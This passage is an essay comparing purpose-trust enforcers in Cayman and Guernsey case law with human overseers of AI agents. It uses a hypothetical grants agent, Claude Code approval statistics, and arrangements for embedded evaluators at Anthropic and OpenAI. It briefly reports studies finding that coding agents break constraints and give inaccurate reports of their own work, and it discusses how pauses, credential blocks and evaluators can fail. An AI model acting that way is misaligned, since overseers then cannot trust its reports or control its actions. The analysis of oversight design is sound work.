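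The people affected by a mistake often know about it long before any reviewer does. A developer whose software is free can immediately tell that an email rejecting it for being too expensive is wrong. If every email from the agent included Tranter's address, two justified complaints in fifty days would reveal twice as many mistakes as her random sample.

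## Powers: what the overseer can stop, direct or change

When Joan Tranter finds a bad grant, she needs to be able to correct it and prevent another. An enforcer's powers mostly work through a court, which suits a trustee who makes a few large decisions a year. Pellworth's agent could spend its whole budget in minutes, so Tranter also needs powers that take effect immediately, before a judge or arbitrator can check them.

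### What an enforcer can do

The Cayman Islands' Trusts Act lists an enforcer's powers in detail. Section 102, which Mr Justice Kawaley set out in the Grand Court case *AA v JTC (Cayman) Limited* (2024), gives an enforcer the same right to sue as a beneficiary and, after a breach, the same "personal and proprietary remedies against the trustee and against third parties".

A personal remedy makes the trustee pay compensation, while a proprietary remedy recovers the property itself, even if someone else now holds it. If the trustee of Nora Finch's newspaper sold the shares to a developer who knew the sale broke the trust, the enforcer could claim them back from the developer. The shares would return to the trust, because the enforcer sues on its behalf.

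An enforcer may also ask the court for directions, and the trust's terms can add powers, such as telling the trustee how to vote the trust's shares. Changing the trust's purpose is harder. In Bermuda, the person appointed to enforce a purpose trust may propose a change, but the court has to approve it.

Under Cayman law, these powers come with a fiduciary duty. The enforcer must act responsibly and try to see that the trustee carries out the trust properly, unless the evidence shows that the settlor intended otherwise.

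### The enforcer who asked first

*AA v JTC* concerned a STAR trust with a purpose and no beneficiaries. The trust deed required the trustee to use the rights attached to the trust's shares as the enforcer instructed in writing. The enforcer had decided to give an instruction that he considered "momentous", and in January 2024 he asked the court to approve it. The judge, Kawaley, approved it at a hearing two weeks later. He published his reasons in April because counsel knew of no earlier judgment on such a request by an enforcer.

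The section of the Act on asking for directions mentions only trustees and personal representatives, who manage the estates of the dead. Kawaley had little difficulty with this, because section 102 gives enforcers a trustee's right to apply. He therefore asked the same four questions that he would have asked about a trustee's decision:

1. Does the enforcer have the power to do this?
2. Has the enforcer genuinely concluded that it is in the interests of the trust and any beneficiaries, or furthers the trust's purposes?
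3. Would a reasonable enforcer reach that conclusion?
4. Does the enforcer have a conflict of interest that prevents the court from approving the decision?

The trust deed answered the first question. On the second and third, Kawaley was satisfied that the enforcer had acted sincerely, thought carefully and taken legal advice. The enforcer had also disclosed what might look like conflicts of interest, and Kawaley found that they were no obstacle.

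These questions leave the decision with the enforcer. A judge who would have chosen differently can still approve a choice that a reasonable enforcer could make. The law treats an enforcer who follows the court's direction as having done their duty. Aleisha Brown explains in *STAR Trusts* that an enforcer who fails to give the court full and frank disclosure loses this protection.

The enforcer could instruct the trustee only because the settlor had written that power into the deed. Tranter likewise cannot assume that a right to complain about the agent includes a right to tell Pellworth how to run it.

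### The G Trust

The enforcer of the G Trust dealt with a less cooperative family. The case produced five judgments between November 2023 and June 2025, according to Collas Crill's article on Mondaq. Two brothers had run a family business whose shares were in a Hong Kong trust. One died suddenly, and the other arranged for the shares to move to a Cayman STAR trust. The widow, a beneficiary of both trusts, challenged the move in Hong Kong.

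While that dispute continued, the Cayman trustee promised not to sell the shares or vote with them without giving 28 days' notice. The widow and her two daughters nevertheless asked the Hong Kong court to appoint a receiver for the shares. Kawaley ordered them to stop. They withdrew the request, made a similar one a week later, and received a second order.

In the 2024 case *In the Matter of G Trust*, heard in the Grand Court of the Cayman Islands, the widow's side argued that it should be the one to oppose a possible correction to a trust document, because the enforcer had indicated support for the trustee. The judge, Kawaley, saw no proper basis for assuming that the widow's side should take this role, since the enforcer was responsible for enforcing the trust. He left the choice of who would oppose the correction to whichever judge heard the request for it.

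The enforcer, supported by the surviving brother's side of the family, then asked the court to make the widow's side pay the others' legal costs. In *Re G Trust* (Grand Court of the Cayman Islands, 2024), Kawaley refused most of this. He concluded that the second request in Hong Kong was probably a mistake "bordering on recklessness" and not a deliberate abuse. But he barred the widow's side from recovering its own costs of the later hearings from the disputed assets. It had already agreed to pay the costs of the first order against it.

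The parties then disputed who should pay the costs of their earlier dispute over costs, which had passed US$1 million. According to Mondaq, the widow's side had offered to settle. The enforcer thought the offer acceptable, but the surviving brother's side ignored it. In June 2025 Kawaley praised the enforcer's "rational encouragement" to compromise and ordered the surviving brother's side to pay half the costs of the widow's side.

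This enforcer was willing to disagree with his former allies, which is some evidence of independent judgment. He was a retired accountant who had checked the widow's allegations against the companies' financial records and found them unsubstantiated. But neither he nor the enforcer in *AA v JTC* was suing a trustee for a breach, which is what critics doubt enforcers will do.

Few cases on enforcers have been published, and many of the people who write about them work for offshore law firms. Carey Olsen's *Written the STARs*, which welcomes *AA v JTC* as the first decision of its kind, discloses that the firm acted for the enforcer. Appleby's *A New 'Star' is Born* (2024) discloses that Appleby acted for the trustee. Collas Crill, which concluded that the two cases "enhance the reputation of STAR trusts", had represented the widow's side early in the G Trust litigation. The firms' articles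 are useful guides to what the judge decided, but the firms have a commercial interest in making STAR trusts look sound.

### Using a power for the wrong purpose

An enforcer can stay within the wording of a power and still misuse it. The leading case on this is the Privy Council's *Grand View Private Trust Co Ltd and another v Wen-Young Wong* (2022), though it concerned a trustee.

In 2001 two Taiwanese brothers, YC and YT Wang, set up two trusts in Bermuda, one for their children and later descendants and the other a purpose trust. Grant (2023), in *How the proper purpose rule should be applied to trusts*, reports that four years later the trustee of the family trust added the purpose trust as a beneficiary, removed all the original beneficiaries, and gave the purpose trust everything. DQ's *Case Law Update* puts the assets at stake at more than US$560 million.

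Macfarlanes' *Exercising powers for improper purposes* explains that the trustee had wide powers to add and exclude beneficiaries. Serle Court's *Grand View Private Trust Co Ltd & Another (Respondents) v Wong* (2022) reports that the Privy Council still unanimously held the change to the beneficiaries void, because it was inconsistent with the purpose for which the trustee was given the power. Serle Court, a barristers' chambers that had eight members in the case, expects the ruling to affect fiduciary powers generally.

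Mithani, in *The Privy Council considers the purpose of a trust*, reports that the judges made it depend on the facts of each case whether a power in a trust must serve the beneficiaries. The rule can therefore work in a trust that has no beneficiaries. Kawaley treated the enforcer's power in *AA v JTC* as fiduciary, so the same limit should apply to it. If the enforcer of the Harbour Courier could instruct the trustee how to vote, he could use that power to remove an editor who took orders from an advertiser, but not to get his nephew the editor's job.

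The same limit would suit Tranter. Suppose she may block any payment, and she blocks one because the developer once criticised her work. Pellworth gave her that power to protect the grants' purpose, so using it to settle a grudge would breach the limit.

### Five powers over an agent

Pellworth could give Tranter any of five powers, which differ in how quickly they must work and how much harm she could do with them. In the table, "outside body" means the regulator or arbitrator that can give Pellworth orders.

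| Power | Speed needed | Who else should confirm it? | How Tranter could misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve an action beforehand | Before the action, without a long wait for the applicant | Nobody, for an ordinary grant | Refuse developers she dislikes, or approve everything unread |
| Pause the agent | Seconds | Nobody at first; the outside body if the pause continues | Hold up the scheme to put pressure on Pellworth |
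| Withdraw the login or the money | Seconds to block the login; no hurry to move money | The outside body, before any money moves | Send the money to a friend's project |
| Reverse an action | Before anybody relies on it | The outside body, if the recipient objects | Take a grant back from an honest developer |
| Change the goal | No hurry | Pellworth and the outside body | Turn the fund to a cause of her own |

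### Approving actions beforehand

Approval seems the safest power, because the agent can't act until a person agrees. The best evidence on how people use it comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, which for a long time asked users by default to approve its actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93 per cent.

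Most requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not necessarily mean that users were careless. But a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. When the company hid a clearly dangerous command among the requests, only 13.6 per cent of 1,053 paid testers refused it.

Anthropic was promoting a product when it published these figures, which it used to explain why an automatic check would replace most of the requests. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the damage. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepted that constant requests wear people down, but he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim about resisting malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

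Users behaved differently when Claude Code showed them a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39 per cent of plans. This suggests that they engage more with a few substantial choices than with a stream of small ones. Many may simply have wanted a different approach, though, so the figure doesn't measure how well people spot danger.

Tranter could not sensibly approve 4,000 actions a day, and approving every grant would leave her checking her own decisions. It would be better for the agent to ask for her approval when it proposes a new way of judging applications. If it had asked before adopting the automated accessibility test, she could have tried the test on a few programs and might have discovered its weakness before the agent paid for the add-on.

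### Pausing

An overseer can pause an agent without being certain that something is wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code interrupted about 5 per cent of turns, a turn being the agent's work between starting and stopping. Experienced users interrupted about 9 per cent, but they also used full automatic approval in over 40 per cent of sessions, compared with roughly 20 per cent for newer users.

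Anthropic suggests that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Few of the common reasons for interrupting look like emergencies. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction, at 32 per cent. Another 17 per cent came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

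The data cover one company's product and mostly software work, from late 2025 and early 2026, and Claude itself classified the reasons. *SWE-chat* (2026), an independent study, found that users interrupted somewhat less often, in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of turns. They objected far more often after seeing a result than while the agent was working, pushing back against its response after about 46 per cent of prompts.

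A late objection is often good enough for a programmer, because she can test the code and discard it before anyone uses it. A late objection to a $50,000 payment is less useful. Tranter would also be less likely than these users to interrupt at the right moment, because they had asked for the work and were often waiting for it, whereas the agent would work through the night without her.

The agent should therefore sometimes pause on its own. In a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57 per cent reported watching their agents and intervening when needed. Developers tended to want check-ins at the points where they had seen things go wrong. For example, 63 per cent of those who had intervened over excessive time or cost wanted the agent to check in when either was higher than expected. Anthropic found that, on complex tasks, Claude Code already stops to ask questions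 more often than users interrupt it, though it may not stop at the right moments.

An agent that has misunderstood its task may not know to ask. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions and found that problems became less frequent over time, but a growing share of them were broken constraints and agents' inaccurate reports about their own work. Some triggers should therefore operate outside the agent. Claude Code's automatic check hands control back to the user after blocking three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Pellworth's bank could similarly freeze payments after rejecting three in a row.

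Tranter should be able to pause the agent without anyone's permission, because the agent would keep acting while she waited for it. To stop her from using the pause as a threat, Pellworth could make each pause lapse after seven days unless the outside body extends it. She should have to give a reason, but only after the agent has stopped.

### Withdrawing credentials and money

A pause may work only if the agent obeys an instruction, but blocking the agent's bank login works whether or not it obeys. Tranter can risk blocking the login by mistake because the bank can restore it the next day.

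The block covers only what the login controls, though, so the agent could still email applicants if it used a different password for that. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that cancelling an agent's action does not remove data it has already copied. Pellworth should give Tranter a list of every account the agent can use, with a way to block each one.

Taking the money away is much more serious than blocking the login. Tranter should be able to freeze the $2 million but never to receive it or choose alone where it goes. If an overseer could transfer the money to an account she controlled, a dishonest one would be more dangerous than a badly programmed agent. An enforcer who recovers property has to return it to the trust, and Tranter's power should have the same limit. The outside body could decide whether to release the money to Pellworth's agent, another manager or the charity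 Pellworth named.

### Reversing what the agent has done

*Task-State Governance* (2026) separates actions that software can reverse from those that somebody can only compensate for, such as by sending a correction after a mistaken message. It classes completed financial settlements as irreversible. Pellworth's agent can restore the old score if it scores an application wrongly, but if it sends a mistaken rejection, the developer may already have abandoned the project by the time it sends an apology. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) also points out that compensation may come only after an action has caused serious harm.

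Few agents can undo much outside their own records. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found that reversing decisions based on bad information was the rarest capability it examined. Agents were even less often able to undo outside effects such as payments.

Anthropic's February 2026 study is more reassuring. Only 0.8 per cent of the 998,481 agent actions it sampled appeared irreversible. At that rate, Pellworth's agent would take 32 irreversible actions a day, fewer than the 40 that Tranter already reads. But nearly half of the sampled actions were in software engineering, where undoing things is unusually easy, and a grants agent sends many more emails and payments. The count also depends on how "irreversible" is defined. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer, which *Task-State Governance* might class as something a second email could put right.

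Pellworth can make its payments easier to reverse. A two-day hold would let Tranter cancel a payment before it left the account. The agent could also pay $5,000 first and the remaining $45,000 after two blind testers had used the software. Once a payment had left the account, Pellworth could recover it only if the grant agreement allowed recovery and the developer still had the money.

Acting quickly helps when a payment is still pending. Once a developer has received a grant, Tranter should be able to request repayment, but the outside body should hear the developer before ordering it. The developer of the add-on may have done exactly what the agent asked and spent the money on wages.

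### Changing the goal

Tranter may sometimes need to change how the agent works without changing what it is for. For example, she might tell it to use blind testers instead of an automated test, which is similar to the enforcer's instruction in *AA v JTC*. Pellworth could let her give such instructions herself. Before giving an expensive or contentious instruction, she could ask the outside body the court's four questions.

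For instance, she might want the agent to stop funding browser add-ons. The outside body would check that her terms of appointment allow this instruction, that she sincerely thinks it would lead to more usable software, and that a reasonable overseer could agree. It would also ask whether she has a conflict of interest, such as a friend who makes competing software.

Tranter should not, however, be able to replace "free software that disabled people can use" with "free software for schools", even if the new cause is good. Her job is to protect the purpose, and an overseer who can rewrite it has no fixed standard to meet. She should only be able to propose a change, for example if the old goal became impossible. Pellworth and the outside body would both have to agree, after hearing from disabled users. Pellworth shouldn't be able to change the goal alone either.

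None of this is urgent. If the goal has become harmful, Tranter can pause the agent while the others consider a new one.

### Stopping the agent and repairing the harm

Courts can move quickly when everyone is ready. The enforcer in *AA v JTC* got his answer in two weeks. In that time, Pellworth's agent would make eight grants at its usual pace, worth up to $400,000.

A contested case takes far longer. The Privy Council (2022) records that the people challenging the transfer of the Wang family's money won in Bermuda's Supreme Court, lost on appeal, and then won in London. That was 17 years after the trustee had given the assets away. A fortune in shares may still be worth recovering after 17 years, but a small developer will have spent a $50,000 grant long before then. Litigation could also cost more than the grants. In the G Trust case, the hearing about costs cost the equivalent of half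 of Pellworth's entire budget.

Some harm cannot be undone by a later order. Pellworth can replace wasted money, but if the agent emails an applicant's medical history to a stranger, Pellworth cannot make the stranger forget it. So Tranter has to be able to stop the agent before anyone has proved that it did something wrong.

But stopping the agent would not undo the harm already done. The add-on's maker would still have the $50,000, blind users would still have software that garbles speech, and developers whom the agent wrongly rejected would still have no grant. Stopping it would also make honest applicants wait longer.

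The outside body therefore needs the power to make Pellworth put things right. It could order the company to replace the wasted money, reassess the rejected applications and warn the add-on's users. It could also set a date for the agent to resume work with a better test. It could extend Tranter's pause until it had decided, much as the trustee's promise in the G Trust case protected the shares while the family argued about who owned them.

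## Independence: who appoints, pays, removes and checks the overseer

Pellworth chose Joan Tranter as its agent's overseer and can currently replace her with someone who complains less. A right to complain, full records and the power to block payments would do little good if she could lose the post for using them. Purpose trusts have a similar weakness. The enforcer watches the trustee, yet the law relies mainly on the trustee to act against a bad enforcer.

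### The trustee as the enforcer's supervisor

In 2008 Heape found this weakness in every purpose trust regime then in force, and asked, "Is this credible?" The Guernsey bill he analysed let the trustee, the settlor, HM Procureur and anyone with the court's permission ask the Royal Court for an order about how an enforcer was doing the job. But only the trustee had a duty to go to court, and only in extreme cases, such as when it had reason to believe the enforcer was refusing to act.

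Suppose the trustee of Nora Finch's newspaper trust charges twice the agreed fee. The trustee is unlikely to report an enforcer who never asks for the accounts, but might tell the court that one who asks every month is unfit. Because the Royal Court, not the trustee, decides whether to remove an enforcer, the removal of diligent enforcers is probably a smaller problem than lazy ones staying in their posts.

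The trust's terms can also give the settlor or somebody else the power to replace the enforcer. Finch could then replace him if she noticed he was doing nothing, but she could also use the power to get an enforcer who obeys her.

The rules on conflicts of interest are limited. A Guernsey enforcer cannot also be the trustee, but Heape found that neither the bill nor Jersey's law prevented an associate of the trustee from taking the post. For example, a business partner of the managing director of Finch's trust company could be the enforcer. Heape inferred that the drafters thought the enforcer's fiduciary duty was enough to control the conflict.

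The bill also barred enforcers from profiting from the post, or helping anyone else to profit, unless the Royal Court, the law or the trust's terms allowed it. This rule would prohibit an enforcer from arranging for his wife to buy the newspaper's offices cheaply, but not from ignoring the trustee's fees out of friendship, because neither he nor his family would make money from it.

Pellworth could easily adopt a stricter rule that excludes anyone who works for the company, sells to it or is related to its managers, and that requires Tranter to report any new connection within a week.

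### Would rotation help?

Heape compared enforcers with company auditors. An auditor checks the accounts that a company's directors prepare. Shareholders rely on this check but can rarely sue the directors or the auditor, because the law usually treats the company as the proper claimant. Heape doubted that a company would remove an auditor for being too lenient, and saw no more reason to expect a trustee to report a lenient enforcer. He proposed that statutes make enforcers step down after a fixed period, as many jurisdictions require of auditors, so that they do not have time to grow close to the trustee.

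No jurisdiction appears to have adopted the proposal, and the recent reforms in Jersey and Guernsey do not seem to include it. A settlor can presumably still write a fixed term into the trust document.

Rotating enforcers would limit how long a lazy one could do damage. It would also give each enforcer a mild reason to be careful, since a successor would read the files and might ask why nobody questioned the trustee's fees.

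But a new enforcer of the Harbour Courier might need a year to learn which advertisers put pressure on the editor. With three-year terms, the enforcer would then be a novice for a third of the time. The trustee would stay on and know more than each new enforcer. A small trust might also struggle to find one suitable person, let alone a new one every three years.

Who picks the successor matters even more. Finch's trust document leaves that choice to the trustee, so rotation would give the trustee a new chance every three years to appoint a friend. Heape's proposal works only if somebody else makes the appointment.

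The loss of knowledge is easier to limit. American law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to hand over after five years but lets the company keep the same audit firm, so some of the people who know the accounts remain. Pellworth could ask Tranter's successor to work beside her for six months.

A single four-year term would suit Tranter better than a renewable one, because an overseer who hopes for a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it. Replacing her would lose less knowledge than a similar change at a newspaper trust, because the agent's log would remain and much of what she had learned about how the agent behaved would go out of date whenever Pellworth changed the model. An organisation that represents blind people could choose her successor.

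### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust that helps oversee the AI company by electing some of its directors, but it does not supervise any particular AI agent. Anthropic and its lawyers published the terms described here in 2023, and later amendments may have changed them.

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its directors may therefore balance profit against the interests of people the company affects and against its stated public benefit, which is to build advanced AI responsibly and in humanity's long-term interest. This status lets directors put safety before profit but, as Anthropic acknowledged, does not make them accountable to anyone except stockholders.

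The Trust is meant to fill that gap. Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain how it works in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They helped design it as the company's outside lawyers, so they know the terms well but are not neutral. Five trustees hold a special class of shares, Class T, which have very little financial value but let them elect directors. At first the trustees could elect one of the five directors, then two, and eventually three. Anthropic said in 2023 that they would elect a majority within four years. The shares also entitle the trustees to advance notice of certain major decisions.

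Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and the serving trustees choose later ones after consulting the company. Each serves a one-year term so that the other four regularly reconsider whether to keep them. A trustee who often disagrees with the others may therefore not be reappointed. The trustees must have no financial interest in Anthropic, which removes one reason to be lenient with the company.

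The trustees can ask for any information or resources reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense far out of proportion to the benefit. An enforcer under Cayman's default rules faces no such exceptions. Unlike an enforcer, though, the trustees can replace directors who keep refusing, without going to court.

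When Anthropic announced a later trustee, it described the Trust's job as selecting directors and advising the board and the company's leaders. It has never presented the Trust as a supervisor of daily business, and in 2023 it expected the trustees to focus on long-range issues such as catastrophic risks from future models.

The trust agreement says who may enforce the Trust, as Delaware's statute permits. Morley and colleagues list the company itself and groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Both are an odd choice to enforce a trust that exists partly to restrain the pursuit of profit. Stockholders have good reason to sue if the trustees hold up a lucrative model, but those who profit from the early release of a dangerous model have little reason to sue the trustees for allowing it. Like the niece who would inherit what the chess library didn't spend,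 stockholders can be relied on to protect their own financial interest, but not the trust's purpose.

The company's right to enforce the Trust raises Heape's problem again, since the trustees are there to watch the company. The company also becomes less likely to sue the trustees once they have elected most of the board, because the directors deciding whether to sue would owe their seats to the trustees.

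A more common worry is that stockholders can override the Trust. The trustees can agree on changes with the stockholders, or with the directors until the trustees can elect a majority of the board. But a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The Trust may cost stockholders money by doing its job, and that is when they would be most tempted to override it.

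Anthropic defends the supermajority rule as a "failsafe", because the Trust is an experiment and such structures are rarely right at the first attempt. The required majority grows as the trustees gain power, so the Trust becomes harder to undo. This defence is reasonable, and even a weak supermajority rule protects the trustees better than ordinary directors are protected, since stockholders can normally vote directors out. But neither Anthropic's account nor the lawyers' gives the percentages, and a 60 per cent threshold would protect the trustees much less than a 90 per cent one.

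Pellworth's scheme has a simpler form of the same weakness, because the company can rewrite Tranter's terms whenever it likes. It could sign a contract with the organisation of blind people, promising not to reduce her powers during her term unless that organisation agrees.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

AI companies have also begun to let outsiders work inside them. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

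A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR, the nonprofit evaluator, had started work on these terms, and said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

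A company's power to remove information from an overseer's report can matter a great deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its broadest conclusions about risk and state whether they depended on the missing evidence.

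METR's team was small, equivalent to two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

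METR still disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to keep its position would probably not have published that. But readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust because they cannot see the evidence.

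Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

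Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced the detailed arrangement and before METR's critical review. That review is some evidence against the charge that METR is too close to the company. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR depends on Anthropic's continued agreement, whereas a bank cannot tell its supervisor to leave.

### Outside evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Critics told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the terms fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said the assessors had narrow assignments and could not read the company's internal Slack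 messages, and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees OpenAI has not approved in advance.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
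| Access | "Employee-like", according to Anthropic | Limited to agreed questions | A handful of models and selected records |
| Company's control over reports | No veto, but can require redactions | Can request redactions of confidential information | Can request redactions; Transluce may publish nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| What evaluators may disclose about limits | Whether redactions affected important findings | How redactions affected conclusions, and which questions they could not assess | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how restrictions affected conclusions |

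Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the deal. This right lets readers discount a report when the company has withheld something important. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

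Under another, more restrictive term, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If Tranter worked under this rule and a Pellworth engineer told her that managers had known about the garbled speech for months, she would need Pellworth's formal confirmation or independent evidence before she could publish that. If Pellworth refused, she could still say that it had refused to confirm something.

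In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce discloses that it takes no payment, but that OpenAI must approve the staff it sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It also states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce hopes to conduct a broader assessment after the pilot, in early 2027, though the details are still open. Like an overseer who hopes for a second term, an assessor who wants to return has a reason to avoid displeasing the host.

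Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee will also receive the unredacted report. Transluce can therefore complain to someone above the managers, which Tranter cannot do. But according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, all but two of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. A committee drawn from the Foundation's board is not an outside body like a court or regulator.

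Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it would be harder to justify for a finding that managers had ignored a warning, since publishing that finding puts nobody at risk.

The four organisations also do different jobs. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may be valuable, but a contractor who helps improve a system is not well placed to hold its operator to account.

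None of these organisations has an enforcer's protection against removal. A Guernsey trustee has to persuade a court to remove an enforcer, unless the trust's terms give somebody the power to do it. Transluce's announcement sets out how to appeal against a refusal of access, but mentions no protection against OpenAI ending the pilot early.

### Dismissing an overseer

An overseer employed by the company can be even more vulnerable. Suppose Tranter were a Pellworth employee and sent the agent's records about the add-on to an organisation that represents blind people. Pellworth might dismiss her for mishandling confidential information, and she might reply that sharing the records was part of her job.

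Outsiders would find it hard to tell who was right. A company needs to be able to dismiss anyone who mishandles secrets, even an overseer. But Pellworth would have investigated the complaint, judged it and imposed the penalty in a dispute over criticism of its own agent. Even if the dismissal was fair, her successor might hesitate to tell anyone outside the company about the next bad grant.

Trust law handles this better where it leaves removal to a court. Pellworth could likewise agree that only the outside body may dismiss Tranter, and only for specific reasons such as dishonesty, a serious breach of confidence or a failure to do the work. If Pellworth thought she had leaked applicants' medical details, it could cut off her access to those files at once and ask the outside body to decide within two weeks. A deputy whom Pellworth had not chosen would take over her other duties in the meantime,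 so that the company could not escape scrutiny by making an accusation.

### Who checks the overseer?

Protecting Tranter from Pellworth also makes it harder to remove her if she is lazy or corrupt. Somebody therefore has to check her, and critics of enforcers object that somebody must then check that person too. The chain must end somewhere, and it can end with people who have a reason to pay attention or whom others can easily watch.

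Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors suggests that overseers could eventually be public regulators. A bank supervisor works for the state, so the bank doesn't hire her or decide how long she stays. If she does her job badly, her agency can replace her, and a legislature can question the agency. This is the best option for companies whose systems could harm many people, though agencies can be short of staff and supervisors can hope for jobs in the industry.

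A $2 million grants scheme is too small to justify putting an official inside Pellworth to watch it. A regulator could still keep a list of overseers, hear complaints about them and remove the bad ones, without examining any grants itself.

A second overseer can check the first. Suppose Tranter recognises half of the bad grants she reviews, and a colleague who reviews the same grants separately also recognises half. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss only a quarter. But if both rely on the agent's accessibility score, they will tend to miss the same grants, and the second overseer will add little. A blind user who never sees the score would be a better partner for Tranter than another programmer who relies on it.

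This can happen only if the overseers look at the same work. OpenAI's four assessors mostly study different questions, so the others may not notice a mistake by one of them. Pellworth could ask a second reviewer to examine twenty randomly chosen grants a year that Tranter had passed, and to report to the outside body. That would cost much less than hiring a second person to do her whole job. It would also discourage Tranter from taking bribes, because she could not know which grants someone else would examine.

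A fixed term removes a bad overseer without anyone having to prove that she was bad, but only when the term ends. An overseer who stopped monitoring the agent in the first month of a four-year term could let it spend the whole budget, so the outside body would still need the power to remove her sooner.

**Outside funding.** An overseer should not depend on the company she criticises for her next fee. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to provide some of its embedded evaluators, but accepts that this is not ideal. According to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

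Evaluators can raise money from sources other than the companies they evaluate. METR, for example, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But donors can have their own aims, and a company that pays an evaluator nothing can still decide what the evaluator sees.

Pellworth could pay four years of Tranter's fees to an independent law firm in advance. The firm would pay her each quarter once she showed that she had reviewed the agreed number of grants, so Pellworth could not withhold her fees. For larger companies, a levy on all operators would keep an evaluator's income from depending on any one company's goodwill.

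Public reports let far more people check an overseer than any formal chain of supervisors does. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of outsiders "verifying" AI companies' safety, because the science of how humanity might lose control of AI is young and companies do not make standard claims that an evaluator could cleanly confirm or refute. Cotra would rather have the evidence published than rely on judgments nobody else can examine.

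Anthropic answers that some evidence would help malicious people or competitors, so evaluators should study it privately and publish reasoned conclusions. Instructions for defeating a safeguard should stay private, but commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold evidence about a risk to the public. Letting the company decide what counts as confidential can also leave readers with little more than a conclusion, as METR's redacted assessment shows.

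Pellworth has much less to keep confidential, so it could publish every grant, every objection Tranter made and its own replies, leaving out applicants' personal details. If Tranter had approved the add-on, a blind user could install it, hear the garbled speech and ask her why she approved it.
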